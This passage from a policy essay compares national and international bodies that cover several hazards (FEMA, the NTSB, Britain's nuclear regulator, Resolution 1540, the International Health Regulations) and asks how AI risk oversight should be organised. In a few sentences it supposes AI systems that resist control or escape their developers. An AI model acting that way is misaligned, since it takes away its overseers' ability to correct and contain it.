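Rivalry between countries makes all of this harder. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under a UN convention on conventional weapons, which could add a protocol on them as it did for blinding lasers. By 2019 the talks had achieved nothing, and Rhodes and Kemp blamed the great powers' lack of interest. The difficulty of verifying compliance probably contributes too. A government can promise that a human will approve every strike, but outsiders have almost no way to check, because the same weapon can operate with or without that approval. Each country would therefore have to trust its rivals to keep the promise.

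The uneven cost of preparing for shared emergencies would remain an obstacle even if everyone were honest and well informed. Suppose a joint exercise would cost one AI company $5 million and save ten organisations, including that company, $2 million each. The exercise would save $20 million in total, but the company would lose $3 million if it paid alone. Governments behave similarly. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, countries put protecting their own populations ahead of an effective global response.

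Mengesha adds two reasons why companies hold back. First, a company that states exactly when it would shut down a model gives up some of its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Second, uncertainty discourages cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When nobody knows how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who would all prefer to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty because they disagree about how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous and do not know what their rivals would do about it.

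### Which separations are worth keeping

Governments could remove some of these obstacles fairly easily. Congress could create a small fund for measures that help several agencies, and ministries could train more people in both AI and biology. Uneven costs are harder to address, but Mengesha suggests giving companies with good emergency plans better access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also put up a bond that they would lose if they broke their commitments. No reorganisation at home can remove rivalry between countries. A new American agency for all three risks would find it as hard as existing agencies do to get information from Beijing or Moscow.

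Other separations protect an institution's access. The WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks and let its doctors in. If those doctors also searched for illegal weapons, a government with something to hide, or one that merely feared an accusation, would have a reason to keep them out. When a country accuses another of using biological weapons, the UN Secretary-General can order an investigation under a separate procedure, which the WHO has agreed to give technical support but does not run. This gives the investigators medical expertise and keeps the doctors at some distance from the accusation, an arrangement that a merger would end.

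Companies that build AI models should also stay separate from the people who judge whether those models are safe. Officials need enough access to understand a model, but they can't check it independently if they rely entirely on the developer's account. Independent checking is the main benefit of redundancy, according to the theory. The limits on the telecommunications agency's mandate also have a purpose. Some opponents of widening it feared that governments would use the agency to control what appears on the internet.

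Secrecy about how to build nuclear weapons is the clearest reason for keeping AI and nuclear experts apart. American law treats such information as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. This makes it awkward to test AI models, because a company's testers may not know whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, and the officials who do know are not free to explain. The Federation of American Scientists praises a partnership on nuclear safeguards between Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, so the two sides can evidently work together without making the secrets public.

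Officials have to be careful even about short answers. If they told a company whether each of a model's replies was right or wrong, 20 well-chosen questions could in principle single out one design from about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A single verdict on whether the whole model is safe to release would reveal far less.

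## National case histories: agencies that cover several hazards

Governments sometimes merge agencies that deal with different dangers, and sometimes split them up again. These reorganisations are a rough test of the arguments for and against separation, because the structure changes while the work stays much the same. None of the five cases here put AI in the same agency as another hazard. Two joined nuclear and biological work, and these are about the closest precedents available.

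### FEMA and the all-hazards idea

Until 1979 no single American agency coordinated the federal response to disasters. In 1977 the state governors' association asked the president to put the scattered programmes into one office. Jimmy Carter's plan to do so took effect on 1 April 1979 and created FEMA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). FEMA took over fire prevention from the Commerce Department, flood insurance from the housing department and earthquake work from the White House science office, and it also became responsible for civil defence. Carter expected the merger to save on duplicate administration and give Congress one body to hold to account.

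Four days before FEMA opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Carter later gave FEMA the job of checking evacuation plans for the areas around nuclear plants, but left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate the plants. The commission still licenses reactors and considers FEMA's findings when it does. So for most of its history, the best-known all-hazards agency has dealt with reactor accidents through a standing arrangement with a specialist regulator.

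In the 1980s FEMA spent much of its effort on preparing for nuclear war. It was slow to help after Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, took over in 1993 and shifted the agency's focus to natural disasters. Its response to the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California got much better reviews. The merged agency had neglected one of its jobs for another, as critics of mergers would predict, but a new director corrected this without a new law.

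After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a law that put FEMA inside the new Department of Homeland Security. The move took effect in March 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026), the law also narrowed FEMA's mission and gave many of its functions to the department's secretary. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people, and federal help came late. A 2006 law reversed many of the changes but left FEMA in the department.

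FEMA's 2003 move into the Department of Homeland Security was probably not the only cause of the failure in New Orleans. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had little background in disasters, and the Army Corps of Engineers had built the levees that failed. The mayor did not order everyone to leave until the day before the storm arrived, and many residents had no car. FEMA's earlier and later record also makes it hard to believe that the move alone was to blame.

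| | Poor reviews | Better reviews |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA independent | Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Northridge earthquake, 1994 |
| FEMA inside Homeland Security | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Hurricane Sandy, 2012 |

The table shows that FEMA could do well or badly in either position. It can't show that structure made no difference, because the disasters differed in size and kind. The 2006 law may have helped FEMA respond to Sandy, but so may an experienced administrator, Craig Fugate, and the memory of Katrina.

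Congress is considering a bill that would make FEMA independent of the Department of Homeland Security again, give it cabinet rank and delete "acts of terrorism" from its stated mission. A House committee voted 57 to 3 for the bill in September 2025. Supporters argue that mixing disaster relief with national security weakens relief, while opponents expect a costly reorganisation that leaves the main problems in place. FEMA would still cover more than natural disasters. During a disaster, its administrator would direct the government's Nuclear Incident Response Team, a role now held by the secretary of homeland security.

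The FEMA overhaul bill had not reached a vote of the full House by July 2026, as Davidson (2026) noted in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*. President Trump's review council reported in May with proposals that stopped short of dismantling FEMA but could reduce the number of disasters it supports, according to PBS's *Trump-appointed FEMA review board reveals recommendations for changing the agency* (2026). The council's proposals and the bill differ on FEMA's relationship to the Department of Homeland Security. In August, Hamilton became FEMA's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term, Frank (2026) reported in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*. In November he told a House panel that the agency needed immediate and lasting reform but gave no details, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency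 management changes* (2026).

### What FEMA can share between disasters

The argument over where FEMA belongs has had little effect on how widely governments use it. In 1980 Carter sent it to set up a processing centre for Cuban refugees. The Congressional Research Service found that FEMA deployed eleven times in 2022 and 2023 for events outside the main disaster law. During Covid-19 the White House put FEMA in charge of coordinating federal operations, and in 2021 it helped to run mass vaccination sites. It could provide staff, contracts and transport for a pandemic much as it would for a hurricane, but it relied on the health department to say which vaccines were safe and who should get them first.

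National planning rules make a similar distinction. FEMA has states assess themselves on 32 capabilities, divided among prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Only planning, public warning and operational coordination apply to all five. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on assessments from ten states that had recently had disasters. The share of response targets that states said they could meet ranged from 12% in one state to 90% in another. A national all-hazards framework evidently does not guarantee that every state has the means to carry it out.

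Governments often fund shared capabilities through programmes meant for one hazard. Between 2014 and 2024 FEMA awarded almost $15 billion through its three main preparedness grants. About $10.9 billion of this, or 73%, came from two programmes that Congress had set up to counter terrorism. States may use those grants for other disasters only if the spending also helps them prepare for terrorism. A mobile command centre qualifies, because officials can use it in a flood or wildfire as well as after an attack. But a state whose worst danger is flooding still has to justify the purchase as preparation for terrorism.

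FEMA's wide remit has also stretched it. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) raises the concern that more deployments and too few staff could affect the agency's ability to coordinate. FEMA's workforce fell from 24,348 in September 2024 to 21,117 in March 2026, according to the CRS's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. The CRS reported in May that drafts of the review council's report had caused conflict over a proposal to cut staff by half, and that the final version still recommends a smaller workforce. Cuts prompted by a dispute over hurricane aid would also weaken the response to an engineered pandemic.

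### The White House health unit

The National Security Council, the US president's foreign and security policy staff, set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence after the West African Ebola epidemic. In May 2018 John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, merged it with the staff who worked on arms control and on terrorists' use of weapons of mass destruction. He wanted a smaller staff with less overlap. The directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the council.

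Two former officials argued about the result in the *Washington Post* in March 2020. Beth Cameron, who had run the original unit, wrote that the White House had lost a team dedicated to spotting outbreaks early and prompting the government to act. She thought this had contributed to the slow response to Covid-19. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied that the work had continued, that the biodefence experts were still there, and that it made sense for one office to cover natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological weapons.

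Both were defending offices they had run. Their disagreement is still useful because it is partly about whether expertise or clear responsibility matters more. A merged office can keep every virologist and still lose the senior person who would call the health secretary in an emergency. Even in a separate office, that person may have too little influence to get a response.

The events of early 2020 don't show whether a dedicated team would have made a difference. White House staff were discussing the virus in January, and Trump restricted travel from China at the end of that month. In February the test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proved faulty, and for weeks the country could test very few people. A dedicated team might have pushed harder for a replacement, but it might also have been ignored, since the president was publicly playing down the danger. Britain and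 Italy had not made this merger, and both had many deaths in the first wave.

Even a small effect could have mattered a great deal. If infections double every four days, measures that start eight days earlier start with a quarter as many people infected. An office that saved eight days would have been worth far more than its salaries, but nobody can separate an effect that small from the other causes of delay afterwards. An international index published in October 2019, more than a year after the merger, ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness. That is a reason to distrust formal measures of readiness, including the presence or absence of a particular office.

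Joe Biden restored the separate directorate in January 2021 and put Cameron back in charge. In 2022 Congress went further and created a White House pandemic office by law. These decisions are weak evidence that a separate directorate was the right choice, since a new president had good reason to reverse an unpopular decision by the last one. Earlier presidents had also closed White House health security offices and then reopened them after an attack or an epidemic, so the unit's position seems to have depended a good deal on recent crises.

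### One office for weapons of mass destruction

The closest American attempt at a joint nuclear and biological agency began in December 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security created the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. The new office combined the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which looked for smuggled nuclear material, with much of the Office of Health Affairs, which ran an air-sampling programme called BioWatch. Congress put the office into law a year later. An official told Defense Daily that it would apply the authorities and methods built up for nuclear detection to chemical and biological threats (*New CWMD Office Will Integrate Chem-Bio Needs Into DNDO Business Model*).

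Radiation passes through the walls of many containers, so a detector at a port can find some materials in seconds while a lorry drives through. Pathogens give off no such signal. BioWatch drew air through filters that staff then took to a laboratory, and a result could take more than a day. The two programmes could share buyers, training staff and contacts in city police departments, but skill with one type of detector was of limited help with the other.

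Official audits criticised the department's biological work. In 2021 its inspector general found that BioWatch covered fewer than half the states and did not test for every known threat agent. Congress's auditors warned the same year that the planned replacement for BioWatch relied on technology that might not work. They also reported low morale in the office. In 2019 the *Los Angeles Times*, which had interviewed more than 30 current and former employees and contractors, reported that the department had quietly cut back several programmes. The report led the senior members of both parties on the congressional homeland security committees to ask whether the office was struggling with its mission, according to HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*.

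The merger did not cause most of these problems. BioWatch dated from 2003, auditors had questioned how well it worked long before 2017, and the department had already abandoned one replacement for it in 2014. The new office seems to have inherited a weak biological programme and not fixed it. It is unclear whether a separate health office would have done better, since the old one had not fixed the programme in a decade.

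The office was then dismantled in stages. In 2022, Congress let the department move some of the office's functions elsewhere. The Trump administration later proposed closing it entirely, and the 2026 spending act, which became law on 30 April, did so, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* explains. The office's funding was reassigned by type of work rather than by type of weapon.

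| Work | New home | 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| Training, help for cities and states, biological support | FEMA | $217 million |
| Risk analysis and the biosurveillance centre | Department headquarters | $57 million |
| Research and forensics | Science and Technology Directorate | $54 million |
| Radiation and other detectors | Mostly Customs and Border Protection | $46 million |

Patrick Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical security, thought some of this was sensible. Border officers use the large radiation detectors, and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. But an assistant secretary led the office, and a civil service coordinator now takes that role. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) expects the subject to lose influence as a result. Before the closure, an opinion piece in The Hill argued that the office's networks and trust with local officials mattered as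 much as its equipment, and that cities hosting the 2026 World Cup would need them. A tournament without an attack would not refute that argument, because attacks with such weapons are rare anyway.

The new arrangement may not last either. The administration's 2027 budget request, published on 3 April 2026, would gather most of the strategy, intelligence, research and biological monitoring into a new office within the federal cybersecurity agency. Congress enacted the split almost four weeks later, so the request may already be out of date. If the plan went ahead, some staff would change employers twice in about a year.

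The office closed amid wider cuts, so its closure does not prove that joint offices fail. Between September 2024 and March 2026, before the act closed it, its staff fell by 39%, from 223 to 137. Over the same period the cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff and the science directorate about a quarter, and neither had gone through this merger. The office's own record does not settle the matter either. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* counts 1,020 operations, meetings, training sessions and exercises in a year, but these measure activity. A more useful figure would be how much harder the office made it to smuggle a bomb or release anthrax, which is much more difficult to obtain. This is the multitask problem again, and it would have existed under any structure.

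### Britain's nuclear inspectors

Britain moved the opposite way, from a general safety agency to a specialised one. It had set up a nuclear inspectorate after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. In the early 1970s a committee under Lord Robens criticised the country's many separate workplace safety laws and inspectorates. Parliament responded by creating the Health and Safety Executive, which absorbed the nuclear, factory and mine inspectors in 1975.

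The arrangement lasted for more than 30 years without a reactor accident on the scale of Windscale. By the late 2000s, the government wanted new nuclear power stations, but the inspectorate couldn't hire enough experienced nuclear engineers to assess the designs because the industry paid more than the civil service. In 2011 the inspectors became the Office for Nuclear Regulation, at first still inside the Executive. Since April 2014 the Office has been a separate public corporation, with more freedom over pay and most of its costs recovered from the companies it regulates.

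The timing makes the reasons for the 2011 split harder to identify. The Fukushima disaster in Japan happened three weeks earlier, although the British plans were older. Under international standards, a nuclear regulator should also be effectively independent. And if pay was the main problem, the government could perhaps have dealt with it by exempting nuclear inspectors from the usual pay scales. Britain has had no major reactor accident since Windscale, so accident records cannot show whether the split made anyone safer.

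Parliament had divided the work by hazard, but it combined nearly all the functions within the nuclear hazard. The new Office also took charge of security at civil nuclear sites, the accounting of nuclear material, the transport of radioactive material and even ordinary workplace safety on nuclear sites. Safety and security inspectors can give conflicting advice about a locked door, because a door that keeps out a thief may also slow an escape from a fire. Putting safety and security in one organisation gives somebody the job of resolving such conflicts.

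Britain still does not have a single nuclear regulator. Environmental agencies control radioactive discharges and assess new reactor designs jointly with the Office for Nuclear Regulation. In November 2025 a review for the government, led by the economist John Fingleton, argued that nuclear developers had to satisfy too many bodies and proposed a commission to bring those bodies' decisions together. Britain was therefore considering a merger to improve coordination between specialists, a decade after it left an earlier one because specialists were hard to hire.

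An AI inspectorate would have even more trouble hiring, because AI companies pay far more than a government can. The chief of a joint agency who had to treat laboratory inspectors and AI testers alike would struggle to pay the testers more. This is a reason to keep AI regulation separate, or at least to let a joint agency set different pay for different experts.

### Investigators who do not regulate

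The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in American aviation, shipping, railways, pipelines and road transport. Congress created it in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, and made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. It has about 400 staff. It cannot write rules or fine anyone, but it can publish its findings and recommend changes, and the department must say within 90 days whether it will accept a recommendation.

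The Board still has separate investigators for each kind of transport, since a person who understands jet engines may know little about gas pipelines. But they share specialists in human performance and laboratories that examine broken metal and read data recorders. This has let the Board trace some causes across kinds of transport. For example, tired pilots, lorry drivers and ships' officers make similar mistakes, and in 1989 the Board asked the department for a coordinated programme of research on fatigue in all of them.

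The National Transportation Safety Board's lack of regulatory power had serious consequences in the 1970s. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The Board recommended changes to the door. The Federal Aviation Administration could have ordered them but settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. Two years later a door on another DC-10 failed near Paris, and 346 people died. A body that both investigated and regulated might have acted sooner, but it might also have been slower to admit that it had approved a faulty door.

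Independence also does not ensure that an investigator finds a danger before an accident. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the Board found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near Reagan National Airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. The aviation regulator already had the data, but the pattern became a national issue only after the crash gave a separate body a reason to look for it.

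American airline travel became extremely safe during the Board's lifetime, and supporters can credit the Board with some of the improvement. But it has made recommendations about road safety for just as long, and about 40,000 people a year still die on American roads. The value of a good recommendation seems to depend mostly on who receives it. Airline travel has a few large operators, trained crews and a strict regulator, all of which private motoring lacks.

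The Board has already investigated an accident involving AI. In 2018 a test car that Uber had fitted with a self-driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators examined how the software had classified the woman, why the safety driver was looking at a phone, and why the company's oversight was so weak. Methods from earlier accident investigations were useful for most of this. The Board also relies on engineers lent by manufacturers, because nobody else knows the machines as well, and AI regulators will find this practice familiar. The Board limits the risk of bias by writing the final analysis itself.

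### Sharing by function

Sorting the five cases by the work people did, instead of by the hazards they covered, makes the mixed results easier to understand.

| Function | Main evidence | What transferred between hazards | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | FEMA | Warning, transport, contracts, coordination | Medical and nuclear expertise |
| Investigation | Transportation Safety Board | Laboratories, interviewing, work on human error | Knowledge of each kind of vehicle |
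| Assessment and early warning | White House unit; Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office | Security contacts, some biological expertise | Detection methods |
| Regulation | Britain's nuclear inspectors | General safety law | Reactor engineering, competitive pay |

The case for a shared body is strongest for emergency response, as the theory of shared defences would predict, and specialists can join the operation when it starts. A single body also seems to work well for investigating different kinds of accident, partly because investigators arrive after the event and have months to bring in people who understand the machine. But a regulator has to judge a reactor design or an AI model before anything has gone wrong, and it needs its own staff who can tell when the company is mistaken.

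Assessment is awkward to share, although in theory it should be the easiest function to combine. Besides writing assessments, the White House unit had to notice a warning and make busy departments act on it, which requires rank and undivided attention. The biosurveillance centre in the weapons office depended on other agencies for its data, and auditors reported in 2015 that many of those agencies saw little value in what it sent back. Joint analysts need a supply of information and a reader with the power to act on it, and a merger doesn't automatically provide either.

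This ranking could easily be wrong. It rests on one or two cases per function, so an apparent difference between response and regulation may be a difference between FEMA and one British agency. If sharing had no effect and each of the four functions came out well or badly by chance, there would be 16 possible patterns, and a writer with some knowledge of government could invent a plausible reason for most of them.

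Reforms that follow disasters also tend to look better than they are. If an agency mishandles one major disaster in three, whatever its structure, and the government reorganises it after each failure, the next response will go well two times out of three and the reorganisation will get the credit. The changes at FEMA after Katrina and at the White House after Covid-19 both followed failures. People also remember these five cases because somebody fought over them. A merger of two county offices that saved a little money and upset nobody would be just as relevant, but hardly anyone would have written about it.

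A better test would compare countries that organise the same function differently. Britain has separate accident investigators for air, sea and rail. The Dutch Safety Board covers all three, as well as industry, health care and the government's handling of crises. It has investigated the shooting down of an airliner over Ukraine and the Dutch response to Covid-19. But both countries have very safe airlines, so fatal crashes are too rare to show which system is better. Researchers would have to use measures that provide more data, such as how long investigations take and how many of their recommendations are carried out.

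## International case histories: agreements that cover several hazards

An international arrangement can cover several dangers only as far as governments agree, because nobody can impose one on countries the way a national government can merge two agencies by passing a law. Governments have agreed on common rules against smuggling, joint planning of aid, one system of health warnings and a fixed division of labour in radiation emergencies, but almost never on common inspections.

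### One law against three kinds of weapon

In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped to build Pakistan's bomb, admitted on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. His network included private firms, one of which made centrifuge parts in Malaysia when the country had no dedicated law on such exports. The weapons treaties mainly regulate states, which left a gap for private suppliers. The UN Security Council was already negotiating a resolution to close this gap and adopted it that April.

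The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) places three duties on every state. A state must not help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire or use these weapons. It must also control related materials by accounting for and guarding them, policing its borders and licensing exports.

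One text could cover three technologies partly because the UN Security Council declared the spread of all these weapons a threat to international peace. This allowed it to set binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, according to a briefing paper from the British think tank Chatham House. Negotiators therefore had to win over the Council's 15 members instead of nearly 200 governments.

Agreement was also easier because the resolution was aimed at terrorists, who are not represented on the Council, and did not require any government to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. It explicitly leaves the weapons treaties unchanged, along with the work of the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate. Much of the daily work is also similar in all three fields. Once specialists have decided which goods need a licence, a customs officer can check the papers for a fermenter in much the same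 way as those for a centrifuge part.

Some governments disliked the method. According to the Acronym Institute, states and observers asked during the negotiations whether the Council was acting as a legislator, and whether the resolution would legitimise the weapons some states already had. The final text dealt with many of these concerns, but some distrust remained. A similar resolution on AI would probably meet more distrust, because the two countries with the strongest AI companies both hold vetoes.

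### What states have done about it

By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent the Council's committee a first report on their laws and controls, according to the United Nations. That is a high share, but the Council had asked for the reports within six months, and a state can submit one without changing its laws or controls. Only two states had sent additional information in the latest reporting period. Liberia last reported in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

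National laws are a better test. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted export control legislation, 22 years after the Security Council made such controls compulsory. The others may control some exports through customs law, but the region includes major ports, and smugglers could use any one with weak controls.

The resolution sets no penalty for a state that falls behind. The committee, made up of all the Council's members, relies on advice, training and matching states that need help with states that offer it. The United Nations has counted 33 requests for help from 24 states. The committee can also be slow to agree. In 2025 its members failed to adopt a work programme after six revisions of the draft. Laura Navalta, a British diplomat, told UNODA that the 2026 programme needed only one draft, partly because it avoided subjects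 likely to cause disagreement.

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon since 2004, but none had done so before, so we can't tell how much the resolution has reduced the risk.

### Whether the resolution could cover AI

The resolution does not mention AI. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that it covers an AI system only as a "means of delivery". The Council defined that term as a missile, rocket or other unmanned system "specially designed" to deliver one of the three kinds of weapon. This definition would include an autonomous drone built to spray anthrax, but not a chatbot that helped someone grow anthrax, because the chatbot was designed for general use. Punzi wants the Council to widen the resolution to cover AI's influence on the development and spread of these weapons.

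The resolution's definition of "related materials" may leave more room for AI than Punzi allows. It includes technology that could be used to make a weapon, provided that the technology is covered by an international arrangement or appears on a national control list. A government might therefore bring a powerful model under the resolution by listing it. The United States added the weights of the most capable closed models to its own list in January 2025, then announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Lawyers could dispute this reading, and one country's list might not oblige other countries to act.

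In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini describes either amending the resolution or adopting a new one on emerging technologies. AI models are easy to copy, so a duty to account for and secure a model would make sense only while the sole copies are on a company's servers. Nicolini is mainly concerned with AI-enabled weapons, such as the autonomous drones in Libya's civil war, so the resolution she has in mind might do little about engineered viruses.

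Loss of control over AI would fit even less well. In 2004 the Council defined a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" acting without a state's authority, and it was not thinking of software that acts on its own.

So far, UN officials have made more progress on using AI to carry out the resolution. In November 2025 UNODA proposed an AI tool to help national authorities identify controlled goods, and in June 2026 it was still seeking partners and funding. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a statement on AI in which four countries in the Council made no claim to govern the technology. The full review of the resolution due in 2027 would be a natural time to propose widening its scope.

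### Shared aid, separate projects

In 2002 the G8, a group of large industrialised countries that then included Russia, launched the Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction. Its members promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, initially for work in Russia. The priorities were to destroy chemical weapons, dismantle old nuclear submarines, dispose of fissile material and find jobs for former weapons scientists. These tasks have little in common technically, but all needed foreign money and Russian permission.

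The Partnership pairs donors with projects through a matchmaking process (Davenport, 2026, *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*). It does not pool its members' money in one fund. The Global Partnership's *How We Work* says the Partnership's 31 members meet twice a year to review progress and discuss threats, and specialists work in four subgroups. The Global Partnership's *CBRN Security* describes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as "all very different", each needing its own approach. In 2025 nearly half of the projects were nuclear or radiological, more than 100 were biological and 56 were chemical.

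| Year | Projects | Total value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 182 | $534 million | $2.9 million |
| 2024 | 424 | $1.92 billion | $4.5 million |
| 2025 | 344 | $3.13 billion | $9.1 million |

These totals come from the Global Partnership. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of projects fell by about a fifth while their value rose by almost two-thirds. Whether the Partnership grew depends on which figure is used, and neither measures risk. The original target was $20 billion in one decade. Canada, which hosted the 2002 summit, says the Partnership proved its sceptics wrong by delivering more than $25 billion, but that took two decades.

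The Global Partnership hired Chatham House for its first independent evaluation, which appeared in February 2026. The evaluators looked at 13 projects or groups of projects out of thousands. According to the Partnership's summary of the findings, it played a "decisive role" in reducing the risks it was set up to address. But some members do little, work loses continuity when the presidency changes, and too much depends on a few funders and enthusiasts. Only 18 members reported projects in 2024. The evaluation is better evidence of how members cooperate than of how much they have reduced the risks.

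Such aid can help destroy the weapons a government declares, but finding undeclared ones takes inspectors or spies. In 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, almost 40,000 tonnes, partly with foreign money. The next year attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of a type that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

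The Global Partnership has begun to address AI. In June 2025 the Partnership held a workshop with weapons specialists and technology companies. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) records the participants' view that existing efforts on new technologies were largely "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc". They suggested a common risk assessment, joint exercises and more contact with small technology firms, which may know little about weapons. Later that year the Partnership launched a strategy covering AI, gene editing, 3D printing and drones.

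The Global Partnership's *Innovation for Mitigating Proliferation & Countering Threats of WMD* describes the next step, an 18-month pilot that was due to start in spring 2026. Governments and technologists are to agree on a common vocabulary, look for future risks and opportunities, and design trial projects in "sprints". This is an easy way to bring in AI experts because nobody has to amend a treaty. But the Partnership's mandate covers AI only where it helps someone build, detect or stop weapons of mass destruction. Members would have to widen that mandate before they could pay for research on AI systems that resist control.

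### One reporting rule for germs, chemicals and radiation

By the 1980s, the International Health Regulations no longer covered any diseases except cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS was not on the list when it appeared, so China had no duty under the regulations to report it. The revised regulations, which took effect in 2007, cover illness "irrespective of origin or source", so they can also require countries to report a chemical leak or a release of radiation.

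This wide scope has a practical advantage. Doctors who see a hundred people collapse may not know for days whether the cause is a germ or a poison, and a government does not have to settle the matter before it warns the WHO. Officials ask four questions instead:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
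4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO of an event if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes: Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade? A chemical spill that poisons a town and is flowing down a river towards a border meets the first and third criteria. Governments must report smallpox, SARS and a few other diseases without applying the questions. If a reported event falls within the IAEA's competence, the WHO must tell the IAEA immediately. Governments therefore use one reporting system, while specialists still handle the cases.

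In practice, the system still deals mostly with infections. Every international emergency that the WHO declared from 2007 to 2025 concerned an infectious disease, and it did not declare one for the Fukushima reactor accident in 2011. When governments assess their own readiness each year, they tend to give chemical and radiation emergencies some of the lowest scores.

Covid-19 was the hardest test of the regulations. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on a Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked China for confirmation on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. Its emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January. By the time the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, 18 countries outside China had reported a total of 98 cases.

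An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It was just as critical of what happened after the declaration, calling February 2020 a lost month in which many countries waited to see what would happen. Better reporting could have saved about a week before the declaration, but governments wasted more than that after being warned. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected them, and the WHO still needs a country's consent to send in investigators.

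An outbreak of a virus that someone designed with AI would already fall under the regulations. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals might too, since the definition of an event includes anything that creates a potential for disease. The regulations would not cover a model that escaped from its developer without making anyone ill. To include such an escape, governments would have to define a reportable AI event, require companies to report it to a national office, and choose a body to which the WHO could pass the report. Advocates have generally preferred to copy the reporting duty into a separate agreement, as in the Strategic Foresight Group's proposed compact.

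The four questions might be the most useful part to copy. The Hugging Face attack was unusual and could arguably have spread across borders. An official could have answered yes to both of those questions without knowing why the models had behaved as they did.

### Fixing roles before a radiation emergency

The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The international organisations that would have to respond to such accidents also set up a committee, which has published a joint radiation emergency plan since 2000.

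The plan sets out in advance who does what. The IAEA coordinates and gathers technical information, and the WHO deals with health. The UN's food agency advises on contaminated crops, weather services forecast where the wind will carry the radiation, and Interpol can help if someone caused the release deliberately. More than a dozen organisations take part, each within its existing mandate, and none commands the others. The organisations also rehearse together, and in June 2025 more than 70 countries joined an exercise simulating an accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant.

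The organisations used the plan after Fukushima, but the IAEA mostly passed on information that Japan had confirmed, because its role did not include forecasting how the accident might develop. Many governments wanted such forecasts, and later in 2011 they gave the IAEA the job. An agreed division of labour prevents disputes over known tasks, but it can leave out a task that nobody expected to need.

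The plan is also of limited use when nobody admits to an accident. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 at levels too low to harm the public. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. International organisations could compare measurements but couldn't make any government explain them.

If an AI system caused a reactor accident, the plan would apply as it stands. Other AI emergencies have no notification treaty or lead agency. Under a similar plan, the telecommunications agency might handle networks, Interpol the criminal inquiry, and national AI institutes the examination of the model. Mengesha's scheme for filing crisis plans in advance is the closest proposal, though it centres on companies. This may be the easiest of the four arrangements to copy because none of the organisations would have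 to give up authority, but governments agreed to the two nuclear conventions only after a disaster.

### Why inspections stayed separate

It is easier for one agreement to cover several hazards when the same measure works against all of them. Donors can pay for fences around laboratories or reactors, and a telephone line can carry any kind of warning. Inspection is harder to combine because inspectors have to know what to look for, and that depends on the hazard. They can check a declared stock of nerve agent or uranium by weighing it, but weighing is little use for bacteria, since a few can multiply into a dangerous quantity within days, in equipment that also makes vaccines.

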